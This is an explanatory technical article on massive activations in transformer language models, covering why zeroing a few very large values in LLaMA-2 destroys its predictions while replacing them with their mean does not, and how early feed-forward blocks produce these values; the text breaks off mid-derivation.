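# Massive activations as attention biases: what happens when they are set to zero or replaced by their mean

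## Background: hidden states, attention and very large activations

Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Massive activations are a few numbers inside a transformer language model that grow thousands of times larger than the numbers around them. Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen and colleagues (2024) named and documented them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, across several model families including LLaMA, Mistral, Falcon and GPT-2. They argued that these numbers act as fixed biases, constants that the network depends on regardless of the input text. Their main evidence was that setting the numbers to zero in a running model ruined its predictions, while setting them to their mean left the predictions almost unchanged.

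### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Much of this research uses LLaMA-2, a family of open-weight models from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, the version with about 7 billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 entries. Each position in the vector is called a feature dimension, or "channel" in some papers.

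The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA2-7B. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer, and each number in that vector is an activation. Some papers count blocks instead of layers, so the feed-forward block of layer 2 may appear elsewhere as block 4.

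No block overwrites the hidden state. Each one computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Shangwen Sun, Alfredo Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step as

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)),$$

where $H_i$ holds the vectors of all tokens as they enter block $i$ and $F_i$ is the computation that the block performs. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

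$$H_{i+1} = H_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_j)).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. If an early block adds 2,000 to one feature dimension of one token, the 2,000 stays in the stream until some later block adds roughly −2,000 to the same place.

RMSNorm, the function inside the formula, rescales a vector to a fixed length before the block reads it. For a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, define it as

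$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_k = \frac{h_k}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}\, g_k, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}.$$

The factors $g_k$ are learned gains, one per dimension. Without them, the normalized vector always has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B. Multiplying every entry of $h$ by ten therefore leaves the output unchanged, so the block receives the proportions between the entries but not their overall size. The rescaling applies only to the copy that the block reads. The residual stream keeps its full magnitude, so an activation can reach the thousands even though the network normalizes the input to every block.

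This arrangement is standard, but some models differ. GPT-2 and Phi-2 use LayerNorm, an older function that also subtracts the vector's mean. The original transformer normalized after adding the update. Normalizing before each block has largely replaced that design in language models, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies.

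### Attention and attention sinks

In an attention block, the model multiplies each normalized hidden state by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The query of one token determines what it looks for, the keys determine how well other tokens match, and the values carry the content that the block passes along. The standard formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

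$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of the tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For each token, the model takes the dot product of its query with every available key, divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and turns the scores into weights. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors. In the language models discussed here, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Each attention block does this in parallel in several heads, each with its own matrices. LLaMA2-7B has 32 heads per layer.

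Softmax is the step that turns scores into weights. Given scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it assigns token $i$ the weight

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}.$$

The weights are all positive and sum to one. Suppose a token can attend to four tokens, and all four scores are −5. Each token then gets a weight of 0.25, just as it would if all the scores were +5, because only the differences between scores matter. If one score rises to 0 and the others stay at −5, that token gets about 98% of the weight. Giving every token a low score therefore doesn't switch a head off. The head always returns a weighted average of value vectors, which is near zero only if the heavily weighted vectors are small or cancel each other.

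Attention weights must sum to one, and trained models tend to place much of this weight on tokens that carry little meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that Llama-2-7B attends heavily to the first token in all heads above the bottom two layers. When they replaced the first four tokens of a text with line breaks, the model still attended to them, which suggests that it attends to these tokens because of their position rather than their meaning. They called such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to the sum-to-one rule. When a query matches no token well, the model must still assign the weight to some tokens, and nearly every later token can attend to the first ones.

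An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Su and colleagues exclude tokens that attract a lot of attention because they are informative. The sinks they list are first tokens, strong delimiters such as periods and newlines, and words with little meaning of their own. Several newer models, including Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS, have modified attention mechanisms that weaken attention sinks.

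### Loss and perplexity

After the last block, the model converts each hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as a prediction of what comes next. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

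Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.88 for LLaMA2-13B on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Lower perplexity is better, and a value of 4.88 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among about five equally likely options. Since $\ln 4.88 \approx 1.59$, its average loss is about 1.59 nats per token, where a nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm.

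A model that guessed uniformly over LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$ nats per token and a perplexity of 32,000. This perplexity is a useful reference point for a damaged model, but a model that confidently predicts the wrong tokens scores even worse. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, a rise in loss from about 1.6 to about 8.5 nats raises perplexity from 5 to 5,000.

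### How large, how many and where

Mingjie Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude of the hidden state. (They take the median over the vectors of all tokens in the input at that layer.) They describe the definition as loose. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, apply it as a strict test:

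$$\max(|h|) > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad \max(|h|) \ge 1000 \cdot \mathrm{median}(|h|).$$

The largest magnitudes that Mingjie Sun and colleagues recorded in one layer of three models show the gap that the definition tries to capture.

| Model | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 157 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 0.4 |
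| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 303 | 0.3 |

In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation is about 13,000 times the median. The fifth largest, at 157, meets the first condition but is only about 780 times the median, and the paper counts at most four massive activations in this model. A short sentence produces around 40,000 activations per layer, and apart from the massive ones, 99% are below about 1.1 in magnitude. LLaMA2-70B has activations above 15,000. In Google's Gemma-3 models, Owen and colleagues note values above 65,536, the approximate limit of the 16-bit number format in which many models run.

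Massive activations occur at regular positions. In LLaMA2-7B they are always in feature dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token of the input and on the first period or newline. An input therefore has four of them, or two if it contains neither a period nor a newline. These activations appear in the output of layer 2 and remain nearly constant until layer 30. LLaMA2-13B has them in dimensions 2100 and 4743, on the first token only. In Mixtral-8x7B they also occur on delimiters and on words such as "and" and "of". Shangwen Sun and colleagues call the tokens that carry massive activations spike tokens.

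Mingjie Sun and colleagues offer a plausible but untested reason for these locations. The first token is the only one that takes part in every prediction within a sequence, and a delimiter carries so little meaning that a model can store something else there with little loss.

The choice of first token makes papers harder to compare. Input to many models normally starts with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues left out of their main experiments. When they added it, the massive activations stayed where they were in the two smaller LLaMA-2 models, but some moved to the BOS token in Mixtral-8x7B. According to *House of Cards* (2024), a BOS token in first position always carries massive activations, but certain ordinary first tokens in Mistral-7B do not. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, even with the BOS token in place.

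Tokens with massive activations, called spike tokens, are usually also attention sinks. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common view that massive activations cause the sinks. Shangwen Sun and colleagues accept that pretrained models use massive activations to produce sinks, but they argue that sinks do not require them, because changing the normalization can suppress the massive activations and leave the sinks in place.

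### Outlier features are a different phenomenon

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) described another kind of large value in *LLM.int8()*, two years before the term "massive activations" was introduced. While trying to store language models in 8-bit numbers, they found that a few feature dimensions reduced the precision of all the others. They defined an outlier feature as a dimension with magnitudes of at least 6.0 that affects at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, these outliers appeared at about 75% of token positions, all within six dimensions.

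An outlier feature is therefore a whole dimension that is moderately large at most tokens, while a massive activation is a single very large value at one token. Two spike tokens in a text of 4,096 tokens are 0.05% of the positions, far below the 6% threshold. Using a version of the Dettmers criterion, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them was a dimension that holds massive activations.

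Removing outlier features also harms a model. When Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% when they set the same number of random dimensions to zero. That experiment changed values at most tokens in the text, so we cannot infer from it what a handful of massive activations on one or two tokens contribute.

### Bias, zeroing and mean replacement

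A linear layer computes $y = Wx + b$, where the product $Wx$ changes with the input $x$ and the bias $b$ is a learned constant. A printout of LLaMA-2's architecture in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) shows no bias in the query, key, value and output matrices of its attention layers. If attention in these models needs a constant term, that term must come from somewhere else.

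Mingjie Sun and colleagues propose that the spike tokens produce an implicit attention bias, which is a nearly constant term in the attention output that originates in a token of the input. An explicit attention bias, or KV bias, produces such a term from learned key and value parameters that the designer adds to each attention head.

The claim that massive activations act as biases means that the model needs their values, but that these values need not depend on the text. Zeroing tests whether the model needs the values. The experimenter sets the chosen activations to zero at one layer during a forward pass, lets the later layers compute as usual, and measures how much the predictions worsen. Mean replacement tests whether the values need to depend on the text. The experimenter sets the same activations to their average over many input sequences, which removes their variation between texts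 while keeping their typical size.

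## The original experiment: setting activations to zero or to their mean

Before Mingjie Sun and colleagues set unusually large values inside a transformer to zero, other teams had done the same to whole feature dimensions. They found that a model with hundreds or thousands of dimensions could depend heavily on fewer than ten of them.

### Earlier removals of whole dimensions

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) worked mainly with BERT, a family of models that process a whole passage at once and are trained to fill in masked words. BERT uses the older arrangement, with LayerNorm after each update, so its output is the hidden state that the next layer receives. LayerNorm has a learned scaling factor and a learned bias for each feature dimension. The team looked for dimensions in which both values were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least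 half of the layers, and loosened these thresholds for two of their six models. BERT-base, which has 768 dimensions and 12 layers, had two such outlier dimensions, 308 and 381.

The experiment removed a dimension by setting its scaling factor and bias to zero in all layers. This changes only 24 parameters per dimension in BERT-base, but the dimension becomes zero for every token after every layer. Removing both outlier dimensions raised BERT-base's loss on masked words in WikiText from 2.30 to 4.53. The same procedure raised the loss of RoBERTa, a related model, from 1.99 to 7.85, a rise in perplexity from about 7 to about 2,570. Removing two random dimensions instead gave losses of 2.31 in BERT-base and 2.00 in RoBERTa.

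One example is a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* with six masked words. RoBERTa filled the gaps almost as well as before when two random dimensions were removed. It put "dinner" where "action" belonged and changed unmasked words when the two outlier dimensions were removed instead.

They also tested BERT-base on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. When they fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on each task and then removed the two dimensions, scores fell by between 8.6 and 44.1 points. Removing random pairs of dimensions lowered scores by about one point at most. When they removed the outlier dimensions before fine-tuning, the finished models lost no more than 2.9 points. BERT can therefore learn these tasks without the two dimensions, and most of the damage comes from removing them after the model has come to rely on them.

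Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed the same number of LayerNorm parameters in BERT-base, but chose those with the largest biases anywhere in the network. The loss rose to 3.42, compared with 4.53 for the two outlier dimensions. Size explains part of the damage, but zeroing the same dimension in layer after layer made it worse.

The effect was weaker in GPT-2, which predicts the next token and normalizes before each block. Zeroing the feed-forward weights that write to one dimension raised its loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but doing this for six dimensions at once multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

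Dettmers and colleagues removed at most seven outlier dimensions from larger next-token models. The rise in perplexity they reported would take a model from 13.3, where their 6.7-billion-parameter model started, to between about 93 and 146. To measure the effect on attention, they zeroed the dimensions just before an attention block computed its queries, keys and values, treating each layer separately so that errors couldn't build up across layers. On average, the largest attention weight fell from about 40% to about 20%, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by at most 0.3 percentage points. The large values were therefore related to how strongly attention concentrates on a single token, but the test couldn't link the effect to particular tokens because it changed the dimensions at every token.

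An experiment on LLaMA-2 came closer to zeroing massive activations. According to Mingjie Sun and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2023 that zeroing an outlier weight in the normalization of LLaMA2-13B causes a catastrophic drop in performance. The weight belongs to dimension 2100, one of the two that hold massive activations in this model. But a normalization weight multiplies its dimension for every token, so zeroing it removes both the massive activation on the first token and the ordinary values of all the other tokens in that dimension from a block's input.

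### Changing two or four numbers

Mingjie Sun and colleagues changed single activations on single tokens and left the model's parameters alone. They made the edit at the layer where massive activations first appear. If $h_{t,k}$ is the activation of token $t$ in dimension $k$, and $M$ is the set of places that hold massive activations, the edited hidden states are

$$\tilde{h}_{t,k} = \begin{cases} c_{t,k} & \text{if } (t,k) \in M, \\ h_{t,k} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

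Zeroing sets $c_{t,k}$ to 0. Mean replacement sets it to the average value of that massive activation over 100 sequences from RedPajama, an open dataset for training language models.

In LLaMA2-7B they edited the output of layer 2, where $M$ typically has four places. For the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", these are dimensions 1415 and 2533 on both "Summer" and the period after "warm". In LLaMA2-13B they edited the output of layer 4, where $M$ has only two places, dimensions 2100 and 4743 on the first token, which was an ordinary word because the inputs had no BOS token.

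For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the experiment changes only four of roughly 16.8 million activations in one layer's output in LLaMA2-7B, and two of about 21 million in LLaMA2-13B.

The team made the edit only once per forward pass. Once is enough because the residual stream carries the change forward, so activations set to zero at layer 2 are missing from layer 3 onwards unless a later block writes them again. The edit itself does not change the spike tokens' other activations or the hidden states of other tokens.

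"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" measured the effect in two ways. The first was perplexity on WikiText, web pages from C4 and books from PG-19. The second was average "zero-shot" accuracy, meaning without worked examples or further training, on five sets of questions: BoolQ (yes/no questions), PIQA (everyday physical knowledge), WinoGrande (choosing which of two words fits a sentence), and ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science).

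### How much the values vary between texts

Before editing anything, Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured how much massive activations change from one text to another. They recorded the two largest activations in each model over 100 sequences. For comparison, they also recorded activations at positions whose average magnitude ranked at the top 1%, the top 10% and the median of the hidden state. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each.

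| Position | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,556.8 ± 141.0 | −1,277.5 ± 14.6 |
| Second largest | −1,507.0 ± 83.0 | −787.8 ± 8.0 |
| Top 1% | −0.14 ± 0.6 | 0.9 ± 0.7 |
| Top 10% | 0.0 ± 0.5 | −0.3 ± 0.8 |
| Median | 0.2 ± 0.3 | −0.3 ± 0.6 |

Both massive activations have the same sign and nearly the same size in every text, with a standard deviation of about 5.5% of the mean in LLaMA2-7B and about 1% in LLaMA2-13B. At most of the other positions, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so the sign of the value often changes from text to text.

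Massive activations are nearly constant only relative to their size. A standard deviation of 141 is about 700 times as large as a typical activation in the same hidden state, so in absolute terms they vary more than anything around them. This variation would barely change the next block's input if the two massive activations on a token grew and shrank together, because RMSNorm keeps only the proportions between entries. The matching percentages in each model are consistent with this but don't prove it, since two values can have equal relative spreads and still vary independently.

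In LLaMA2-13B, both massive activations are on the first token, which can attend only to itself. Later tokens can't affect them, so the spread of about 1% comes only from differences between the first tokens of the 100 sequences.

The table covers only the two largest activations. LLaMA2-7B has up to four, and the paper gives no spread for the third and fourth.

### What happened to the predictions

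The results for the original models and both interventions were as follows. Lower is better for perplexity and higher is better for accuracy.

| Model | Intervention | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | PG-19 perplexity | Mean zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
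| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Zeroing two activations in LLaMA2-13B multiplied its perplexity on WikiText by about 1,170. The model's loss rose from about 1.59 to about 8.65 nats per token, and the typical probability (geometric mean) it gave to the correct next token fell from about 20% to about 0.017%.

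Uniform guessing would give a perplexity of 32,000, and the damaged model's perplexity is five to seven times lower, depending on the text. This doesn't show that the model still uses context, because some tokens are far more common than others, and a predictor that used only token frequencies would also beat uniform guessing. WikiText was the easiest of the three texts for the intact model but the hardest for the damaged one.

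For LLaMA2-7B, the paper reports the perplexity after zeroing as "inf" on all three texts without explaining why, so we can't use perplexity to compare how much zeroing harmed the smaller and larger models. The accuracy scores are more useful here and are almost the same, at 36.75% and 37.50%.

These scores are no better than chance. BoolQ, PIQA and WinoGrande offer two answers to each question, and the two ARC sets usually offer four, so random guessing would average about 40% over the five sets. The intact models scored about 29 and 32 points above that level, and zeroing removed the whole advantage. A damaged model can score slightly below 40% if it keeps favouring one kind of answer and that kind is less often correct.

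Mean replacement had almost no effect. The largest change in perplexity was on PG-19, where LLaMA2-7B rose from 8.57 to 8.59, an increase in loss of about 0.002 nats per token. In LLaMA2-13B, perplexity was unchanged to two decimal places on every dataset. Accuracy fell by 0.01 points in one model and 0.02 in the other. LLaMA2-7B's massive activations vary more, so they usually lie further from the mean that replaces them, which may be why only its perplexity changed. With differences this small and only two models, the evidence for this explanation is weak.

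Mingjie Sun and colleagues computed the averages on RedPajama, separately from the test texts, and then used the same constants when testing on encyclopedia articles, web pages, novels and exam questions. A hundred sequences are enough to estimate such a stable value, because with a standard deviation of 141, the average of 100 independent measurements has a standard error of about 14, or roughly 0.6% of the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B.

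As a control, the team zeroed an equal number of activations whose average magnitude was close to the median. They report no drop in performance but give no figures. This rules out the idea that changing any few activations during a forward pass breaks the models. However, the control does not separate the importance of a value from its size, because zeroing a median-sized activation in LLaMA2-7B changes it by about 0.2, while zeroing the largest massive activation changes it by more than 2,500.

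The edit to LLaMA-2 was much smaller than the earlier removals but did more damage. Dettmers and colleagues changed up to seven dimensions at all tokens and raised perplexity by a factor of 7 to 11. Kovaleva and colleagues removed two dimensions at every token and in every layer of RoBERTa, which raised its perplexity by a factor of about 350. These factors are only roughly comparable because the models and training tasks differ. Still, the LLaMA-2 result shows that changing two numbers on one token at one layer can destroy nearly all of a model's predictive ability.

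### The authors' conclusion

Mingjie Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as "fixed but important biases". The evidence for "important" comes from zeroing. Mean replacement supports "fixed" because it erases the differences between one text's massive activations and another's, which should have made predictions worse if later layers had been using those differences. Predictions barely worsened, at least by these measures, although mean replacement is also a much gentler change than zeroing.

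Their observations of fine-tuned models are consistent with this. In the chat versions of LLaMA-2 and in Mistral-7B-Instruct, massive activations have largely the same values and positions as in the base models, even though instruction tuning changes a model's answers considerably. Mixtral-8x7B is a partial exception, because its massive activations on newlines disappear after fine-tuning.

The team saw the same contrast between zeroing and mean replacement in CLIP ViT-L, a vision model. But Owen and colleagues later found language models in which suppressing massive activations does not cause a collapse.

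The paper explains where massive activations occur by treating them as biases. Under this explanation, they occur at the first token because it is available to every prediction, and at delimiters because these have little meaning to lose. A token with massive activations loses meaning because its other entries are tiny by comparison, so later blocks can read very little of what it originally meant.

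This account of delimiters fits most of the places that the paper lists, such as commas, newlines and the words "and", "from" and "of". It fits LLaMA2-70B less well, because massive activations in that model also occur on some number tokens, including "0" and "2", but not on others. The paper gives no rule for which number tokens have them. It also counts "2" among the words with little meaning, but a digit can matter a great deal in a date or a calculation.

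The same reasoning could explain why massive activations never appear at the very start of the network. Mingjie Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs a few layers to process a token's meaning and pass it to other tokens through attention. After that, it can use the token for storage without losing much. In LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2, which leaves two attention blocks for this transfer. They appear at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and at layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the first token's meaning moves elsewhere in those early layers.

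## How a model produces a nearly constant value

The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557. The model computes it again for every input, from token vectors that differ between texts, rather than storing it as a parameter. Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced this computation in several models, most closely in LLaMA2-7B. They found that one early feed-forward block in that model produces the massive activations, because a few of the block's weights respond very strongly to one direction in the input. Almost any token's vector points in that direction if the token comes first in the text.

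### Rise, plateau and fall

In the paper's measurements, the three largest magnitudes in the hidden state are ordinary at first, jump within one or two early blocks, stay almost level through most of the network, and drop back near the end. Step-up blocks are the early blocks that write massive activations into the residual stream, and step-down blocks are the late blocks that cancel them. In the paper's numbering, odd-numbered blocks are attention and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward.

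| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 (layer 2) | 62 (layer 31) |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 (layer 4) | 78 and 79 (layers 39 and 40) |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 (layer 7) | 70 and 72 (layers 35 and 36) |

In the two LLaMA-2 models, the step-up blocks are in the layers where Mingjie Sun and colleagues first saw massive activations. The step-down blocks write values of about the same size with the opposite sign. Wang (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, attributes the sudden fall near the end to negative eigenvalues of the layer, meaning that the layer reverses a certain direction.

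In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also traced massive activations to a single layer in each model they examined, such as layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. From that layer through the middle layers, the first token's hidden state keeps nearly the same length and direction, even when the inputs come from different tasks. Qwen3-4B doesn't add a special start token, so the similarity can't come from a shared first token.

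In LLaMA2-7B, 57 blocks lie between the step-up and step-down blocks. Their contributions to the affected dimensions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations, so the residual stream carries the values forward almost unchanged. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) asked why none of these blocks subtracts the large values, although any of them could in principle. They studied three Llama-type models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, and Qwen3-1.7B. They scored how weakly each weight matrix responds to a given feature dimension, where 0.5 is an average response and 1 is no response.

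Dimensions with massive activations had median scores of 0.70 to 0.78 for the value matrices and 0.59 to 0.66 for the matrices that read the input of feed-forward blocks. The matrices that write back to the residual stream scored about 0.5. Later blocks can therefore change these dimensions, but their output depends relatively little on how large the values there are. The paper calls this "read-blindness", which is a strong term, since a score of 0.75 still corresponds to a third of the average squared response and each score comes from the layer that responds least to that dimension. The key matrices scored only 0.53 to 0.59, so they respond to these dimensions almost as strongly as to others.

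### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

A feed-forward block in these models multiplies its normalized input $\tilde h$ by two matrices, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, to get two lists of intermediate numbers. It passes the first list through a function called SiLU and multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A third matrix, $W_{\text{down}}$, turns the result into an update for the hidden state:

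$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged (SiLU(5) is about 4.97) and moves large negative numbers close to zero (SiLU(−5) is about −0.03). Shangwen Sun and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through LLaMA2-7B and compared the first list before and after SiLU. For spike tokens in the step-up and step-down blocks, the list's length and direction barely changed. They therefore treat SiLU as the identity for these tokens and leave it out of the formula.

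Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, written as column vectors, and let $w_{k,i}$ be the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ that connects intermediate number $i$ to feature dimension $k$. The update to dimension $k$ is then

$$y_k \approx \sum_i w_{k,i}\,(g_i^\top \tilde h)(u_i^\top \tilde h) = \tilde h^\top U_k \tilde h, \qquad U_k=\sum_i w_{k,i}\, g_i u_i^\top.$$

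The input enters every term twice, so the output is quadratic in the input. Replacing $U_k$ with its symmetric part, $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^\top)$, doesn't change $y_k$. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, which are unit vectors $s_{k,m}$ that it only stretches or flips, each by its own eigenvalue $\lambda_{k,m}$. This gives

$$y_k \approx \tilde h^\top S_k \tilde h = \sum_m \lambda_{k,m}\,(s_{k,m}^\top \tilde h)^2.$$

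For an ordinary feature dimension, no eigenvalue stands out. For a dimension that holds massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is far larger than all the others, so a single term of the sum dominates. Because RMSNorm fixes the length of $\tilde h$ at $\sqrt d$ (with the learned gains folded into the weight matrices), the projection of $\tilde h$ onto the eigenvector $s$ is $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Squaring the projection gives

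$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta.$$

(The paper prints the last expression as $\lambda_k\sqrt d\cos\theta$, without the squares.)

In LLaMA2-7B, where $d$ is 4,096, an input that points exactly along $s$ produces an output of $4{,}096\,\lambda_k$. For an input in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages 1/4,096 and the output averages $\lambda_k$. Real hidden states do not point in random directions, but the comparison shows how one token can get an output thousands of times larger than another even when both inputs have the same length.

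Shangwen Sun and colleagues also found that the dimensions with massive activations share nearly the same eigenvector $s$, which they call the trigger direction. When a token aligns with it, all of these dimensions spike together. Their ratio does not depend on the token, because the angle cancels:

$$\frac{y_k}{y_l} \approx \frac{\lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta}{\lambda_l\, d\cos^2\theta} = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_l}.$$

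The values that Mingjie Sun and colleagues recorded two years earlier fit this prediction. In LLaMA2-7B, the average magnitudes of the two largest massive activations have a ratio of 1.70. In the single input whose five largest values they listed, the ratio is 1.69 between the first and second values and 1.68 between the third and fourth. If the third and fourth belong to the second spike token, its massive activations are less than a third as large as the first token's but in almost the same proportion. For LLaMA2-13B, the ratio of the two largest is 1.62 in both the averages and the single input.

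The ratio is therefore more stable than the values themselves, which still depend on how well a token aligns with the trigger direction. When alignment is consistent, the values vary little. The 5.5% spread in LLaMA2-7B requires a spread of only about 2.8% in the cosine. RMSNorm then removes most of the remaining difference in size.

The shared direction and the fixed ratios both follow if a single intermediate number does most of the work. Shangwen Sun and colleagues report that $W_{\text{down}}$ has abnormally large entries for certain intermediate numbers, and that the matching rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ are almost parallel. If one such number $i$ outweighs the rest, then

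$$S_k \approx w_{k,i}\,\|g_i\|\,\|u_i\|\; s s^\top,$$

where $s$ is the common direction of $g_i$ and $u_i$. This direction is the same for every $k$, and the ratio between two dimensions is simply $w_{k,i}/w_{l,i}$, the ratio of two entries in one column of $W_{\text{down}}$.

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists especially important weights, and their locations agree with this picture. The weights listed for LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B are in the step-up blocks given above and write to massive-activation dimensions 2533 and 4743, respectively. In Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, three of the listed weights are in the same column of one layer's $W_{\text{down}}$, so one intermediate number feeds three feature dimensions.

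### Does the derivation hold in other models?

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* disputes the step that leaves out SiLU. It tests six models from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, and the approximation roughly holds in only one. This is a serious objection to the formula for $U_k$, because the formula sums over all intermediate numbers. The amplifier itself is less affected, because it needs SiLU to be close to the identity only at the few intermediate numbers with very large outgoing weights.

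The paper's alternative account keeps SiLU and still gives a quadratic. It sets one feature dimension $i$ of the block's normalized input to $x$ and holds the others fixed. As $x$ grows, the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector, which is a weighted sum of columns of $W_{\text{down}}$. A column contributes only if its gate weight for dimension $i$ is positive, because SiLU suppresses the others. For dimension 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, one column accounts for 99.98% of the squared weights in this sum. The output's entries therefore have nearly the same proportions whenever dimension 894 is large enough.

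To test whether this dimension matters in practice, the researchers gave LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens, often in different languages. In one sequence, the first token was a Czech word. Its input to the block had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894 and values below 2 in magnitude in all other dimensions. At the four later tokens, dimension 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0. The researchers then fed the block random vectors instead of real tokens. The block produced massive activations when they moved the vector's largest value into dimension 894, but not when they moved it into dimension 0 or 1742.

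In this model, the trigger direction thus lies close to a single feature dimension, and $s^\top\tilde h$ is roughly the value of $\tilde h$ in that dimension. The experiment also shows that the $\cos^2\theta$ formula is incomplete. The formula gives the same output for an input and its negative, but the paper finds that the trigger responds to only one sign, which is positive in some models and negative in others.

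Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also studied the amplifier and concluded that its trigger direction is generic, in that it could amplify many feature dimensions, and that $W_{\text{down}}$ determines which of them receive the large value. This is compatible with the account of a single dominant column, where the intermediate number is available to every dimension but only a few have large weights on it.

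Shi and colleagues add that the normalization just before the feed-forward block also contributes to massive activations. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, its learned gains enlarge the first token much more than the other tokens, mainly in dimensions where the gains are large. The researchers consider the feed-forward block the main source of massive activations and think the normalization influences their scale.

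### Why the first token triggers it

Because the first token can attend only to itself, softmax has a single score to work with and always gives it a weight of 1. The output of each head is then just the token's own value vector, and the whole attention block reduces to a fixed matrix:

$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h_1) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} W_O^{(n)\top} W_V^{(n)\top}\,\tilde h_1 = W_{VO}^\top\,\tilde h_1.$$

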